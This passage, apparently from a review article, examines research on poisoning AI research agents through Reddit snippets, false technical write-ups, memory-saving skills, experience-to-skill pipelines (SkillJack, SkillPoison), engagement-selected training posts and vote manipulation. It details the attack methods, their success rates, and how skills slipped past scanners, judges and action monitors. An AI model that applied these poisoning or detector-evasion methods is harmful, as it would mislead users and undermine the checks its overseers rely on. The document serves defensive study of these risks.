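| Gemini Deep Research | not visible | 12.1% | 102 (citations only) |
| OpenAI Deep Research | not visible | 0.4% | not reported |

The last column counts pages that came up for at least two questions on the same topic. Each open-source agent had such a page in at least 10 of the 11 topics. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners.

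There were only 16 original questions, each reworded ten times, so recurrence mostly measures whether an agent finds the same page when someone rewords a question. The researchers also chose topics where they expected people to rely on community advice. Even so, each agent had at most one recurring page on weight-loss supplements.

A page that recurs across questions may not keep appearing from day to day. In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) analysed a week of citations by four AI models answering voting questions before Japan's February 2026 election. Depending on the policy issue, only 2.7% to 8.8% of the cited pages appeared on every day sampled. But an attacker needs only one page that keeps appearing, and advice on cancelling an internet contract probably changes more slowly than election news. The Cornell Tech study did not measure changes over time.

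### Thirteen words in a search result

Reddit blocks simple programs from fetching its pages, so the three open-source agents normally see only the snippet of about 25 words that a search engine shows with each result. Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results before they reached the agent. For each topic and agent, they picked the user-generated page that had come up most often. Whenever a search returned that page, they added about 13 words to its snippet, promoting a product or service they had invented. They published nothing on the live web, and the agent saw the promotion only if its searches returned the page.

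The attack succeeds only if a search returns the altered text and the agent then mentions the invented product in its report. If searches return the text in 60% of runs, and the agent mentions the product in 45% of those, the product appears in 0.60 × 0.45 = 27% of all reports. The table lists these rates separately. It also includes a version with three altered pages per topic and a test with whole threads.

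| Test | Agent | Altered text returned | Product mentioned, if text returned | Product mentioned, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet, one page | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Snippet, three pages | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
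| Whole thread, three pages | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a mention rate of 38–51% of generated reports for the attack on one page. According to the tables, that range covers only reports for which a search had returned the altered text. Among all reports, the rate was 22–37%.

Even the overall rates seem to leave out some questions. STORM's percentages fit a total of 143 questions, not 176. The difference matches the 33 questions on supplements, for which STORM's searches never returned the altered page. Counting those would lower its overall rate from 37% to about 30%.

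The effect depended on the agent's design and on the topic. Co-STORM cited the altered page whenever it received it. OmniThink filtered out some of the added text because it passes on only the passages most similar to the subject of each part of its report. When the added text reached STORM, the agent always mentioned an invented roadside assistance service but never an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that the model is more sceptical of unknown currencies.

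However, results for a single topic are unstable. In the main experiment, Co-STORM mentioned an invented cancellation service in 41% of the runs in which it received the text. In a separate test of text length, the rate was 72%, although the topic was the same and both texts were about 13 words long. Chance or small changes in wording could explain the difference.

The simulation also skips two obstacles. A search engine's snippet shows only part of a page and might leave out the attacker's words. Moderators might also delete the comment before any search engine indexes it. A single real comment would therefore probably succeed less often than the snippet test suggests.

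### Whole threads

Some agents can read full threads, for example through an archive or the company's own crawler. To imitate this, the researchers fetched full Reddit threads and added about 130 words at the end. The added text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of what the agents received.

In tests that altered three pages, the mention rate when the text was returned was 9 to 12 percentage points lower for whole threads than for snippets. The drop looks smaller in the paper because it compares whole threads with the one-page snippet test. Still, a comment that is a tiny part of what an agent reads can appear in its report a third to half of the time.

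An attacker could use upvotes to move a false comment higher in a thread. Agents often cut long threads short, so they may not read a comment near the end. The researchers mention this use of votes but did not test it. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) provides some evidence from a study that put 10,000 questions to Reddit's own AI search three times each. When the search chose comments to quote from a thread, it strongly favoured those that were already prominent.

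### Questions about supplements

Companies already try to influence AI answers through Reddit. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone therapy for this reason. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a thread that a moderator believed came from the makers of an app for tracking peptide doses. The poster pretended to be an ordinary user asking about cholesterol, then added a link to the app once the thread had comments. The moderator said bots had written some of those comments.

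Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of manipulation with 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts, mostly about peptides and anti-ageing drugs with little evidence behind them. The added text promoted a compound that does not exist. They used only Co-STORM and search snippets. Searches returned the added text for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports mentioned the compound, which is 46.5% of those 99 and 10% of all 460.

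When the agent received the text, the attack worked almost as well as before. The overall rate was lower because the questions covered many different substances, so one page came up for fewer of them. The 10% is therefore a better guide to what an attacker could achieve across a broad subject, while the 22–37% is a better guide to what they could achieve with one question worded many ways. Some reports also mentioned the compound without recommending it. In the paper's example, the report says only that some users had switched to it.

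### Defences the researchers tried

Blocking all eight user-generated sites stops the attack on those sites. When the researchers tested this on Co-STORM with all 176 questions, the average report cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9, and a measure of how varied the sources were fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The average quality score, which a language model assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26. These losses are very small, but the researchers say that blocking degrades reports and argue that the measures miss the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible but untested. Blocking also fails if the attacker writes on a site that isn't blocked.

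A second defence looks for odd text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage, and it can expose attacks that rely on strings of near-gibberish. Here the added text was more fluent than what people write on Reddit, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have removed genuine comments first. Three such measures separated altered from genuine snippets only weakly, scoring 0.62 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing.

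An agent could also ask a language model to judge every snippet. The researchers calculated that checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. They did not report whether these checks would work.

Finally, they tried to detect manipulation in the finished report. Altered reports were more similar to the clean report on the same question (0.86 to 0.89 on one measure) than clean reports on different questions from the same topic were to one another (0.72 to 0.80). This is a weak test because two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, and a comparison with two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. Still, the attack changes only a sentence or two, so a check of the whole report would probably miss it.

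### Commercial systems and newer models

The Cornell Tech researchers did not try their attack on the two commercial products because they could not intercept those products' searches and considered it unethical to post false comments on the live web. Gemini's citations suggest that it reads pages an attacker could edit. OpenAI's product cited user-generated pages three times in 176 reports, compared with 623 times for Gemini. Pages can influence a report without being cited, but these figures suggest that the risk differs greatly between products.

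According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group that tries to corrupt AI systems once used false posts to get DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Many people were involved, so this is weak evidence of what a single comment can do.

Newer models also differ widely. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, money, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a chosen product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted product, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. Results from GPT-4o-mini therefore do not apply to every later model.

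Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product more often when more sources agreed: 39% of the time with one false source, 55% with two different ones and 77% with three. Repeating the same source had almost no effect, and changing the position of the false pages made no significant difference. Usman and Williamson had found that four accounts persuaded agents no better than one, but their agents never saw two of the posts side by side, whereas Gemini 3 Flash saw the sources together.

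Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, also found that rank hardly mattered. They gave two open-source research agents, each running on three different models, documents that supported a false conclusion. One document that looked like a research paper from a respected institution was enough for 54.7% of reports to adopt the conclusion. Without it, none did. Forum posts are easy to plant, but they were the least persuasive style in a comparison using three documents at a time, with 37.5% of reports adopting the conclusion, against 61.0% for papers.

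### From products to procedures

A false procedure can change what an agent does, so it can do more harm than a recommendation for an invented restaurant. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this by asking two models which skill to install for ten high-stakes tasks in OpenClaw. Three false sources recommended a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost never fallen for false product pages, recommended the skill and gave the installation command all ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it also refused to give a useful answer in all ten cases when there were no false sources. In eight of those, it rejected OpenClaw or the idea of installing a skill for it.

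GPT-5.4-mini may have relied on its training data. It ran few searches in the main test, and a model trained on text about the established antivirus programs has a reason to doubt an unfamiliar one. Its training data would include much less about skills, most of which are only months old.

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied an agent that looks up procedures for finding weaknesses in software. Before it starts, the agent searches a library of 8,651 write-ups in which people explain how they solved similar problems. The researchers wrote false write-ups, each with one wrong technical claim and no instruction to the agent. Each took 30 to 60 minutes to write and could mislead every agent that retrieved it. The effect could last longer if an agent saved the claim to its memory.

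The researchers tested the agent on 11 puzzles, each a deliberately vulnerable program it had to break into, and on 11 real vulnerabilities from the public catalogue. In some tests, they gave the agent the false write-up along with the puzzle's files. In others, the agent had its normal tools and had to find the write-up in the library. They counted the attack as successful if the agent's plan depended on a claim that appeared only in the false write-up.

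The paper compares Claude with other models on five puzzles, and Claude accepted the false claim in all five. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted it in all nine of theirs. Some agents then dismissed a real weakness, some pursued one that did not exist, and others identified the right weakness but used steps that could not work. In these tests, the agents had no correct write-up to compare with the false one, which is the best case for an attacker. When the researchers let an agent retrieve correct write-ups as well, it accepted false claims much less often.

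### The verification boundary

According to Park and colleagues, whether a claim succeeds depends on what the agent could use to refute it. They sort claims into three levels and call the division the verification boundary.

| Level | What could refute the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | Code or settings in front of the agent | Agents almost always rejected it |
| Knowledge-verifiable | What the model learned in training | Some models rejected it |
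| Runtime-dependent | How other software behaves when it runs | Agents almost always accepted it |

Suppose a write-up on renaming photographs contains three false claims. The first is that the attached script copies the folder before renaming anything, which the agent can refute by reading the script. The second is that Windows file names may contain a colon, which most models can recognize as false from their training. The third is that a small online photo service keeps every original for a year, so no backup is necessary. The agent probably can't check this last claim using either the script or the model's training.

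The real vulnerabilities followed this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous older ones. It accepted all seven runtime-dependent claims about vulnerabilities published after its training data ended. It rejected an eighth claim, about a recent vulnerability in the database Redis, because it knew how that part of Redis works. An earlier model had accepted the same claim, so which false claims a model accepts can change as models improve.

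However, the researchers assigned the levels for these vulnerabilities partly according to which claims the agent had accepted, so the match between level and result is partly built in. A stronger test would sort the claims before running the agents. The paper also does not report how many times the researchers ran each test, so a rate of 100% for one vulnerability may represent a single run.

One puzzle, which involved a false claim about the database SQLite, shows that the levels are not clear-cut. When the agent worked through the whole task, it rejected the claim after finding code that contradicted it. Elsewhere, the paper lists the same puzzle as one in which every model accepted the claim. Evidence in the files helps only if the agent looks at it and gives it more weight than the write-up.

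### One claim that running code would refute

If agents are misled mainly by claims they cannot easily check, they should do better when a few lines of code are enough to check a claim. Two of the false claims allow a rough comparison.

The first claim concerned how glibc, a standard library on most Linux computers, reads internet addresses written in hexadecimal. An agent that can run programs could use the library to read one such address and see the result within seconds. This would settle the question for the installed version, though a target computer might have a different one. The second claim described a security check in Oracle E-Business Suite, a large commercial product for running companies. An agent without a copy of that product could not learn anything about the check by running code.

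The agents accepted both claims, and they accepted the one about glibc even in the test where they had their normal tools. Park and colleagues report that no agent tried to check a claim by running anything. The boundary they observed is therefore between claims that an agent can refute by reading or remembering and claims that it must take some action to refute. The agents did not check claims of the second kind, even though some are easy to check.

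A change to the prompt helped with these claims. When the researchers told the agent to separate what it could verify from what it could not, acceptance fell from 100% to about zero in all five puzzles tested, including the one about glibc. The agent still did not test the claims, but it marked them as unverified and went back to the puzzle's source code. It would not have that option for a new vulnerability in a product whose code it cannot see.

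Other studies suggest that agents seldom check what they read. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 3,033 occasions on which coding agents read or wrote documentation, and did not observe them checking the result, a step a human developer would take. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) cites experiments in which coding agents followed a written instruction that contradicted the code in front of them. Those instructions came from the project's own files, which an agent has more reason to trust than a stranger's write-up, but the experiments show that even a first-level claim can succeed.

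Zhu and colleagues report the clearest case. Before their experiment, they had five models check each false document using a search engine, and kept only those that all five judged false. When three of the same models then powered research agents, they adopted the documents' false conclusions in more than half of their reports. The models could recognise a false document when that was their whole task, but often did not when it was one source among many. Telling the agents at the start to verify their evidence reduced adoption in one of the two systems from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

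## How does a bad procedure become something the agent has learned?

When an agent reads a false claim, the claim outlasts the session only if the agent saves it to memory, a pipeline turns it into a skill, or a developer trains a model on it.

### The four stages from a record to a skill

*SkillJack*, a Tencent study (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), divides an experience-to-skill pipeline into four stages. Suppose an agent has tidied a folder of holiday photographs, and its software has kept a trajectory, a step-by-step record of what the agent did.

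- **Load:** The pipeline reads the trajectory, which contains the owner's request, the copying of the folder, each renaming and the final count.
- **Transform:** A language model turns the trajectory into a skill with a name ("Rename photographs by date"), a short description, and instructions or code. It leaves out details that mattered only for that folder.
- **Persist:** The software saves the skill in a library, separately from the trajectory.
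- **Route:** When the owner later asks for help with wedding pictures, the software searches the library and gives the agent the skill.

The paper writes the stages as π_L, π_T, π_P and π_R. A trajectory e becomes a new skill s = π_T(π_L(e)). The persist stage π_P then adds s to the library S. For a later request q, the agent receives the skills in π_R(q, S). The agent does not have to reread e, so the later task depends on what the transform stage π_T kept.

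An attacker who plants a poisoned record wants a skill that the router selects, that a detector judges harmless, and that leads the agent to do something harmful. The paper defines the attacker's goal as maximizing the probability that all three happen together, so a skill that the detector always catches scores zero even if the router always selects it.

### Comments that enter an agent's memory

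Memory is a shorter route, because the agent writes to it directly. In *MEMORY Wins All*, a paper prepared for a 2027 conference, Seo, Choi and colleagues tested whether comments on a social feed could reach OpenClaw's memory and bias its later answers on a different topic.

In their scenario, the user has asked the agent for a daily summary of popular threads. The attacker posts comments that start on the thread's subject and then move to an opinion about something else. A comment on phone batteries might end by praising a brand of car, without giving the agent any instruction.

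The attacker also publishes a skill for summarising feeds, which the user has to install for the attack to work. This skill recognises the attacker's comments by a hidden statistical pattern in their wording and has the agent save them. Each saved comment comes with a note about the later decisions it might be relevant to.

The researchers ran a private forum based on Moltbook and filled it with threads modelled on public Reddit discussions. They wrote 7,000 comments about pairs of brands, celebrity dating rumours, US policy issues and pairs of politicians. They then asked the agent for recommendations and opinions, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer leaned towards the attacker's position. Five of the researchers checked 5,160 of these judgements, agreed with 94.2% and corrected the rest.

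Across six smaller models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average of 97.9% of answers favored the attacker's goal, compared with 17.9% when the memory was clean. For GPT-5.5, the share rose from 41.8% to 91.0%.

The bias also affected emails. When GPT-5.5 drafted an email for a user who had expressed no opinion, at least 93.3% of drafts in every category favoured the attacker's position. It also often weakened opinions that the user had stated. The bias was less common when it summarised emails, with the rate falling to 33.3% for celebrity rumours.

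Saved comments had less effect on questions of fact. The researchers planted support for 200 conspiracy theories about historical events, and the agent endorsed 28% of them. When they replaced the famous names with invented ones, so that the model's own knowledge was less useful, the agent endorsed 63%.

A test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows how much of the effect came from the attacker's skill. The table gives the percentage of answers that leaned the way the attacker wanted.

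| Condition | Brands | Celebrity rumours | Policy issues | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean memory | 27 | 45 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Comments, ordinary summary | 22 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Comments selected by the skill | 83 | 14 | 85 | 84.5 |
| Comments selected, with relevance notes | 100 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Without the skill's selection and notes, the honest comments diluted the planted ones, and in three categories the rate was lower than with a clean memory. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about malicious skills that control what an agent remembers, but weak evidence that someone could bias agents just by posting comments.

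Such a skill is hard to recognise because choosing what to save is a normal part of summarising. None of eight skill scanners flagged it in 20 runs each, and it passed ClawHub's own audit. Two scanners flagged a version that saved the comments as instructions to give biased answers. A prompt injection filter caught 7 of the 7,000 comments, but it caught all 7,000 when the researchers added an explicit instruction to save them.

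Seo and colleagues also tested a defence in which GPT-4.1 checks each new memory record for one-sided content. It caught 82.1% of the planted records overall but only 63.0% of those about policy issues, and it wrongly flagged 5.6% of 1,000 neutral comments. The test included no sincere but opinionated comments, and a filter for one-sidedness would probably flag many of those.

### Poisoned records that become skills

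SkillJack applies a similar idea to skills. The attacker can add a poisoned record to the material a pipeline learns from, for example through a shared collection of agents' experiences, but cannot edit the skills the pipeline produces.

The study used 150 trajectories set in a simulated collection of apps. In 130 of them, the agent did something harmful: it leaked data, gained extra access rights, made unauthorised transfers or left a hidden way back into the system. In 65 of these, the text described the harmful action as routine work, such as sending data to an outsider as a "backup". The other 65 described it openly. The remaining 20 trajectories contained no harmful actions.

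Ying and colleagues fed these trajectories to two pipelines, SkillX and Anything2Skill. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extracted the skills, chose which to use, acted as the agent and judged whether each text was malicious. Anything2Skill can read a trajectory as a document or as a conversation, and the table shows both.

| Pipeline | Disguised records that produced skills | Raw records flagged | Extracted skills flagged |
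|---|---|---|---|
| SkillX | essentially all | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| Anything2Skill, document | 41.5% | 100% | 44.4% |
| Anything2Skill, conversation | 10.8% | 100% | 28.6% |

The fall from 98.5% to 11.4% is the paper's best-known result, but the two percentages have different denominators. The first is a share of 65 trajectories, and the second is a share of the 264 skills that SkillX made from them, about four per trajectory. If one skill in four contained the harmful step, even a perfect judge would flag only about 25% of the skills. Splitting each trajectory into several skills could therefore explain much of the fall.

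Disguising the harm also made it less likely to be caught. SkillX skills from the openly harmful trajectories were more than twice as likely to be flagged (27.0%) as those from the disguised ones, and Anything2Skill's document mode refused to make any skills from the openly harmful trajectories.

### Why rewriting hides the problem

The transform stage is supposed to remove detail, but some of that detail is evidence that a procedure is bad. Suppose an agent renames copies of some photographs and then deletes the originals without checking the copies. The trajectory shows every deletion, but the extracted skill might be called "Tidy photographs by date" and end with the step "clear duplicates". A reviewer who reads only the skill can't tell that the "duplicates" were the originals.

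The new name and description can also make a reviewer less likely to flag the skill. Ying and colleagues tested this with 30 skills from SkillX. The judge flagged 11 when given only their contents, but 3 when also given their names and descriptions. For 30 skills from Anything2Skill, the number fell from 14 to 8.

These samples are small and the judge was inconsistent. It flagged 26.7% of the complete Anything2Skill skills in this test, after flagging 44.4% of nearly the same material earlier. The same model also wrote the descriptions, so they might have less effect on a different judge.

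### What SkillJack counted as success

The paper reports that 80% of successful attacks (8 out of 10) persisted after the researchers deleted the poisoned trajectories. Across 25 tasks, the attack succeeded on 17 when the agent had the trajectory itself in its context, on 10 when it used the extracted skills, and on 8 when it used the skills after the deletion.

Deleting the trajectories did not change the skill library, so the loss of two successes was probably random variation in which skills the router chose or how the judge rated them. Whatever the exact figure, an owner who finds and deletes a poisoned record still has the skill learned from it.

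The routing tests used libraries that strongly favoured the attacker. In the SkillX library, 305 of the 356 skills came from poisoned trajectories, and the attack succeeded on 56.2% of the 32 tasks designed to trigger it and 20.0% of 15 ordinary tasks. In the Anything2Skill test, every skill was poisoned, so the agent got a bad skill whatever the task. The attack succeeded on 89.2% of the tasks designed to trigger it and 95.0% of the ordinary ones. Both systems would probably select bad skills much less often from a library of mostly honest ones.

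These tests counted a task as a success for the attacker if the router selected a skill that either the judge or a list of suspicious patterns flagged as malicious, whether or not an agent had harmed anyone. A malicious skill that neither flagged would therefore count as a failure. The paper shows that many extracted skills escape detection and that the router often selects detectable ones, but not how often the router selects a skill that is both undetected and harmful.

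One small test came closer to real behaviour. The agent wrote code for four tasks with poisoned skills in its context, and the code for three of them contained a dangerous call. Code for two clean tasks contained none. The researchers did not run any of the code against live services.

### SkillJack's defence tests

Ying and colleagues tried reviewing skills before they entered the library, monitoring the agent's actions for risky patterns, and combining the two.

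| Pipeline | Defence | Tasks on which the attack still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| SkillX | Review of new skills | 1 of 15 |
| SkillX | Action monitor | 0 of 15 |
| SkillX | Both | 2 of 15 |
| Anything2Skill | Action monitor, 16 patterns | 17 of 20 |
| Anything2Skill | Action monitor, 54 patterns | 4 of 20 |
| Anything2Skill | Review and monitor, 54 patterns | 1 of 20 |

The review is probably less effective than this result suggests. It removed only 9.2% of the poisoned SkillX skills, yet nearly all the successful attacks disappeared. This is partly because the review removes skills that the judge flags, and the same kind of judgement decides whether an attack succeeded. Any harmful skills that the judge missed would have stayed in the library without affecting the score.

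The combined defence did slightly worse than the monitor alone on SkillX. The researchers suggest that after the review removed some skills, the router chose others whose actions did not match the monitor's patterns. That is plausible, but a difference of two tasks in 15 could easily be due to chance.

Anything2Skill described the harmful actions in blander words than SkillX, and the monitor's original 16 patterns missed most of them. The researchers added 38 patterns after seeing which actions got through, so the improved result does not show how the monitor would handle new wording. They also did not measure how often the SkillX monitor blocked legitimate actions. Their main recommendation is to track which records each skill came from, so that deleting a record triggers a review of the skills made from it.

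### SkillJack on two other pipelines

SkillJack did much worse when other researchers tried it elsewhere. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports nine attempts with it on each of two pipelines, Trace2Skill and AutoSkill. An attempt counted as successful only if the finished skill contained the complete target behaviour, which happened three times on Trace2Skill and never on AutoSkill.

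A rival attack called PoisonedEvolution failed in all 18 attempts. Across both attacks, the pipelines rejected 24 of the 36 attempts as unsafe, and nine attempts produced skills with only part of the behaviour.

The pipelines and the definition of success both differed, so this was not an exact replication. Zhang and colleagues also had a reason to highlight the weaknesses of earlier attacks, because they were introducing their own. Still, the results show that a pipeline can stop many poisoned records without any added defence, and that SkillJack's figures for SkillX do not apply to pipelines in general.

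### How true successes can teach a bad habit

SkillPoison, the attack that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses records of tasks that the agent completed correctly. It exploits a habit that works in some situations and is meant to make the pipeline recommend that habit everywhere.

Suppose an agent renames photographs in many folders without first making a local copy, which is reasonable because an online service already backs them up. If a pipeline extracts the rule "skip the copy" from these successes but drops the condition about the online backup, the agent may later skip the copy when renaming pictures that aren't backed up anywhere.

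The paper calls the set of situations in which a habit is valid Γ\*. The attack succeeds if the finished skill contains the habit and applies it in at least one situation outside Γ\*. The attacker works towards this in three steps:

1. Select successful records in which the agent really used the habit and the habit affected the result.
2. Attach notes that credit the habit with the success and describe what would have changed without it.
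3. Combine records from different kinds of task, so that the habit looks generally useful.

The researchers tested three habits. On HANS, which asks whether one sentence implies another, the habit was to say yes if the second sentence appeared inside the first. This fails for "The singer near the dancer fell", which contains the words "the dancer fell" but does not imply that the dancer fell. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the habit was to compare the words and ignore their order. On DS1000, a set of programming problems, the habit was to renumber the rows of a table even when the task required the original numbers.

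The table shows the agent's accuracy with skills learned from ordinary successes and with skills learned under the attack. The failure rate is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong in a way that matched the habit. Both pipelines ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Pipeline | Test | Accuracy, ordinary skills | Accuracy, SkillPoison | Failure rate, SkillPoison | Failure rate, SkillJack |
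|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill | HANS | 94.0% | 24.0% | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| AutoSkill | PAWS | 80.0% | 57.6% | 17.9% | 12.4% |
| AutoSkill | DS1000 | 53.6% | 44.1% | 30.6% | 14.3% |
| Trace2Skill | HANS | 92.0% | 13.0% | 71.1% | 67.4% |
| Trace2Skill | PAWS | 78.6% | 3.8% | 95.7% | 84.4% |
| Trace2Skill | DS1000 | 53.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% | 14.3% |

The 95.71% success rate in the abstract is the highest of these six results. The habit gives the wrong answer on all the HANS questions, so accuracy would drop less on a normal mix of questions. GPT-5.5 was also vulnerable, with failure rates between 17.2% and 52.3%.

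SkillJack did much better here than in the test where it succeeded in three of 18 attempts. For this comparison, the researchers adapted it to promote the same three habits, which look far more innocent than leaking data. Both attacks may work better when nothing in the record would obviously cause the pipeline to reject it.

### What SkillPoison depends on

More records made the attack stronger. On PAWS with Trace2Skill, the failure rate was 23.5% with five records, 73.5% with ten and 95.7% with 15. With AutoSkill, going from five records to 15 raised it only from 1.3% to 17.9%.

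The attack also needed the notes. Without them, AutoSkill's accuracy on HANS was 96%, slightly better than with ordinary skills. It was also 96% when the researchers kept the notes but did not combine records from different kinds of task. Removing only the part of the notes about what would have happened without the habit cut the failure rate on HANS from 73.7% to 1.0% with AutoSkill and from 71.1% to 34.0% with Trace2Skill.

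Zhang and colleagues stress that no individual record is malicious. That is true of what the agent did in each task, but in the notes the attacker makes a one-sided argument to the model that extracts the skill. The attack would be much weaker, at least on HANS, if the pipeline ignored outside notes.

The attacker in these experiments also has unusually good access. They choose all 15 records from which the pipeline forms the skill and can attach a note to each. Someone who publishes a ready-made collection of agent trajectories might have that much control, but a forum user's posts would compete with records of the agent's other work, including some in which the habit failed. The researchers did not test a mixture of attacker-chosen and ordinary records, or any defences.

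### Can the same thing happen without an attacker?

An agent's own history can be just as one-sided as an attacker's selection. If all of an owner's folders have online backups, the agent will see only successes when it skips the local copy. The owner might then buy a camera whose pictures are not backed up anywhere, and skipping the local copy could lose them.

The evidence on whether pipelines make this mistake unprompted is indirect and mixed. One reassuring result is that in SkillPoison's HANS experiment without the notes, accuracy did not fall, even though the attacker had still selected successes that shared the habit.

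In the same paper, the researchers also adapted two ordinary learning methods, ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory, which turn an agent's successes into short lessons or workflows. They used these to produce lessons that described the habit as effective but left out SkillPoison's notes. With AutoSkill, accuracy on HANS fell from 94% to 63% for ExpeL and to 80% for Agent Workflow Memory. On PAWS it hardly changed, and on DS1000 it rose slightly. A lesson that doesn't say when it applies can therefore do harm even without a persuasive note. But the researchers had chosen the habit in advance, and an agent left to itself might have drawn a different lesson.

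On PAWS with AutoSkill, skills formed without any attack gave an accuracy of 80.0%, lower than the 90.5% and 88.6% from the two weakened versions of SkillPoison. These ordinary skills may have contained an overgeneralised rule of their own, but the paper does not examine this or report the agent's accuracy with no skill.

Memory can drift in a similar way. Seo and colleagues had an agent summarise 120 genuine Reddit threads, 30 in each of four categories, save the summaries and then answer one question on each thread's topic. They had planted nothing, yet the share of answers leaning in one chosen direction rose from 45% to 55%. That is a difference of 12 answers, which could be chance. The share reached 73.3% when the agent saved only the comments that leaned that way.

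A direct test would let a pipeline learn from everything an agent does over many rounds and compare the agent with one that has no learned skills. It would also have to check whether the agent used skills outside the situations where they had worked. Cheng and colleagues found that the same skill can help one combination of model and program and hurt another, which suggests that such errors would sometimes appear, even in skills that began with a genuine success.

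### Training on popular posts

When a developer trains a model on popular posts, the posts' influence becomes part of the model's weights, where it is harder to remove than from a file.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested how such training affects a model's abilities. They drew two training sets from a million public posts on Twitter (now X). The "junk" set contained posts shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control set contained posts longer than 100 tokens with no engagement. They further trained four small models on one set or the other, using about 1.2 million tokens per run, and then gave every model the same short training in following instructions.

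The table shows scores out of 100, first for the control set and then for the junk set. The science questions are at school level, and in the long-text tests a model must find or combine information in a long passage.

| Model | Science questions | Long-text tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 |
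| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 |

Every score fell, but the much-quoted results come from the Llama model, which was the most sensitive. The two larger Qwen models lost less than five points on each test. After training on junk, the Llama model often answered the science questions without working through them. Even after ten times as much instruction training, its science score was still 17.3 points below the original model's.

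The posts in this comparison differed in both popularity and length, so the researchers also tested each factor separately on the Llama model. Selecting posts by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for length alone. Selecting by length lowered scores more on the long-text tests (16.9 points against 13.7) and weakened the model's resistance to harmful requests much more. Only the science results support the abstract's claim that popularity is the better indicator of the damage.

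Even there, popularity may not be the cause. The short, popular posts scored about three times as high for negative sentiment as the control posts, so their tone could partly explain the effect.

The damage also depended on how much each training step changed the weights. With steps a tenth as large, the gap between junk and control on the long-text tests shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. On the harder science questions, answered without written reasoning, the gap hardly changed, going from 4.6 points to 4.1.

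Xing and colleagues also trained a larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, on the junk set. Its score on those questions fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They did not train a 70B version on the control posts, so some of that loss may come from further training on Twitter posts of any kind. In the 8B model, control posts accounted for 1.3 points of a 5.9-point loss.

These experiments measured general abilities and did not test whether a model learned any particular false procedure. They are relevant to manipulation because engagement can be a poor way to choose training text even when every like is genuine. If a developer chose text by engagement, a manipulator could also use fake likes to get posts into the training set, but the study did not test this.

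### Votes as training data

Developers also train models on users' reactions to answers, such as a thumbs up or down. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied whether one user could exploit this to teach a model something false in *LLM Hypnosis*. The user cannot write the model's answers, but can ask it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvote the answer whenever the model picks the false one. When the developer trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to make the false statement.

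The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and a training set of 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. The researchers tested an invented animal, false financial news and a way of writing code that switches off a security check.

On two-option multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it. Adding the question to the attacker's prompts raised this to 65%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the attack weakened the model's preference for the correct answer more than it created a preference for the false one. For the false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

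The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. The attack using false financial news still succeeded 73% of the time when the researchers added 10,000 genuine votes, leaving one poisoned vote for every 100 genuine ones. If this holds for larger systems, a developer could not rely on honest users' votes to outweigh an attacker's.

False facts were much harder to plant when the model had to answer in its own words. Training sets of up to 5,000 ratings did not plant them, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the ratings. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. With the original 200 poisoned ratings, however, the model wrote code in the insecure way in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes more easily strengthen something a model already knows how to do than teach it a new fact.

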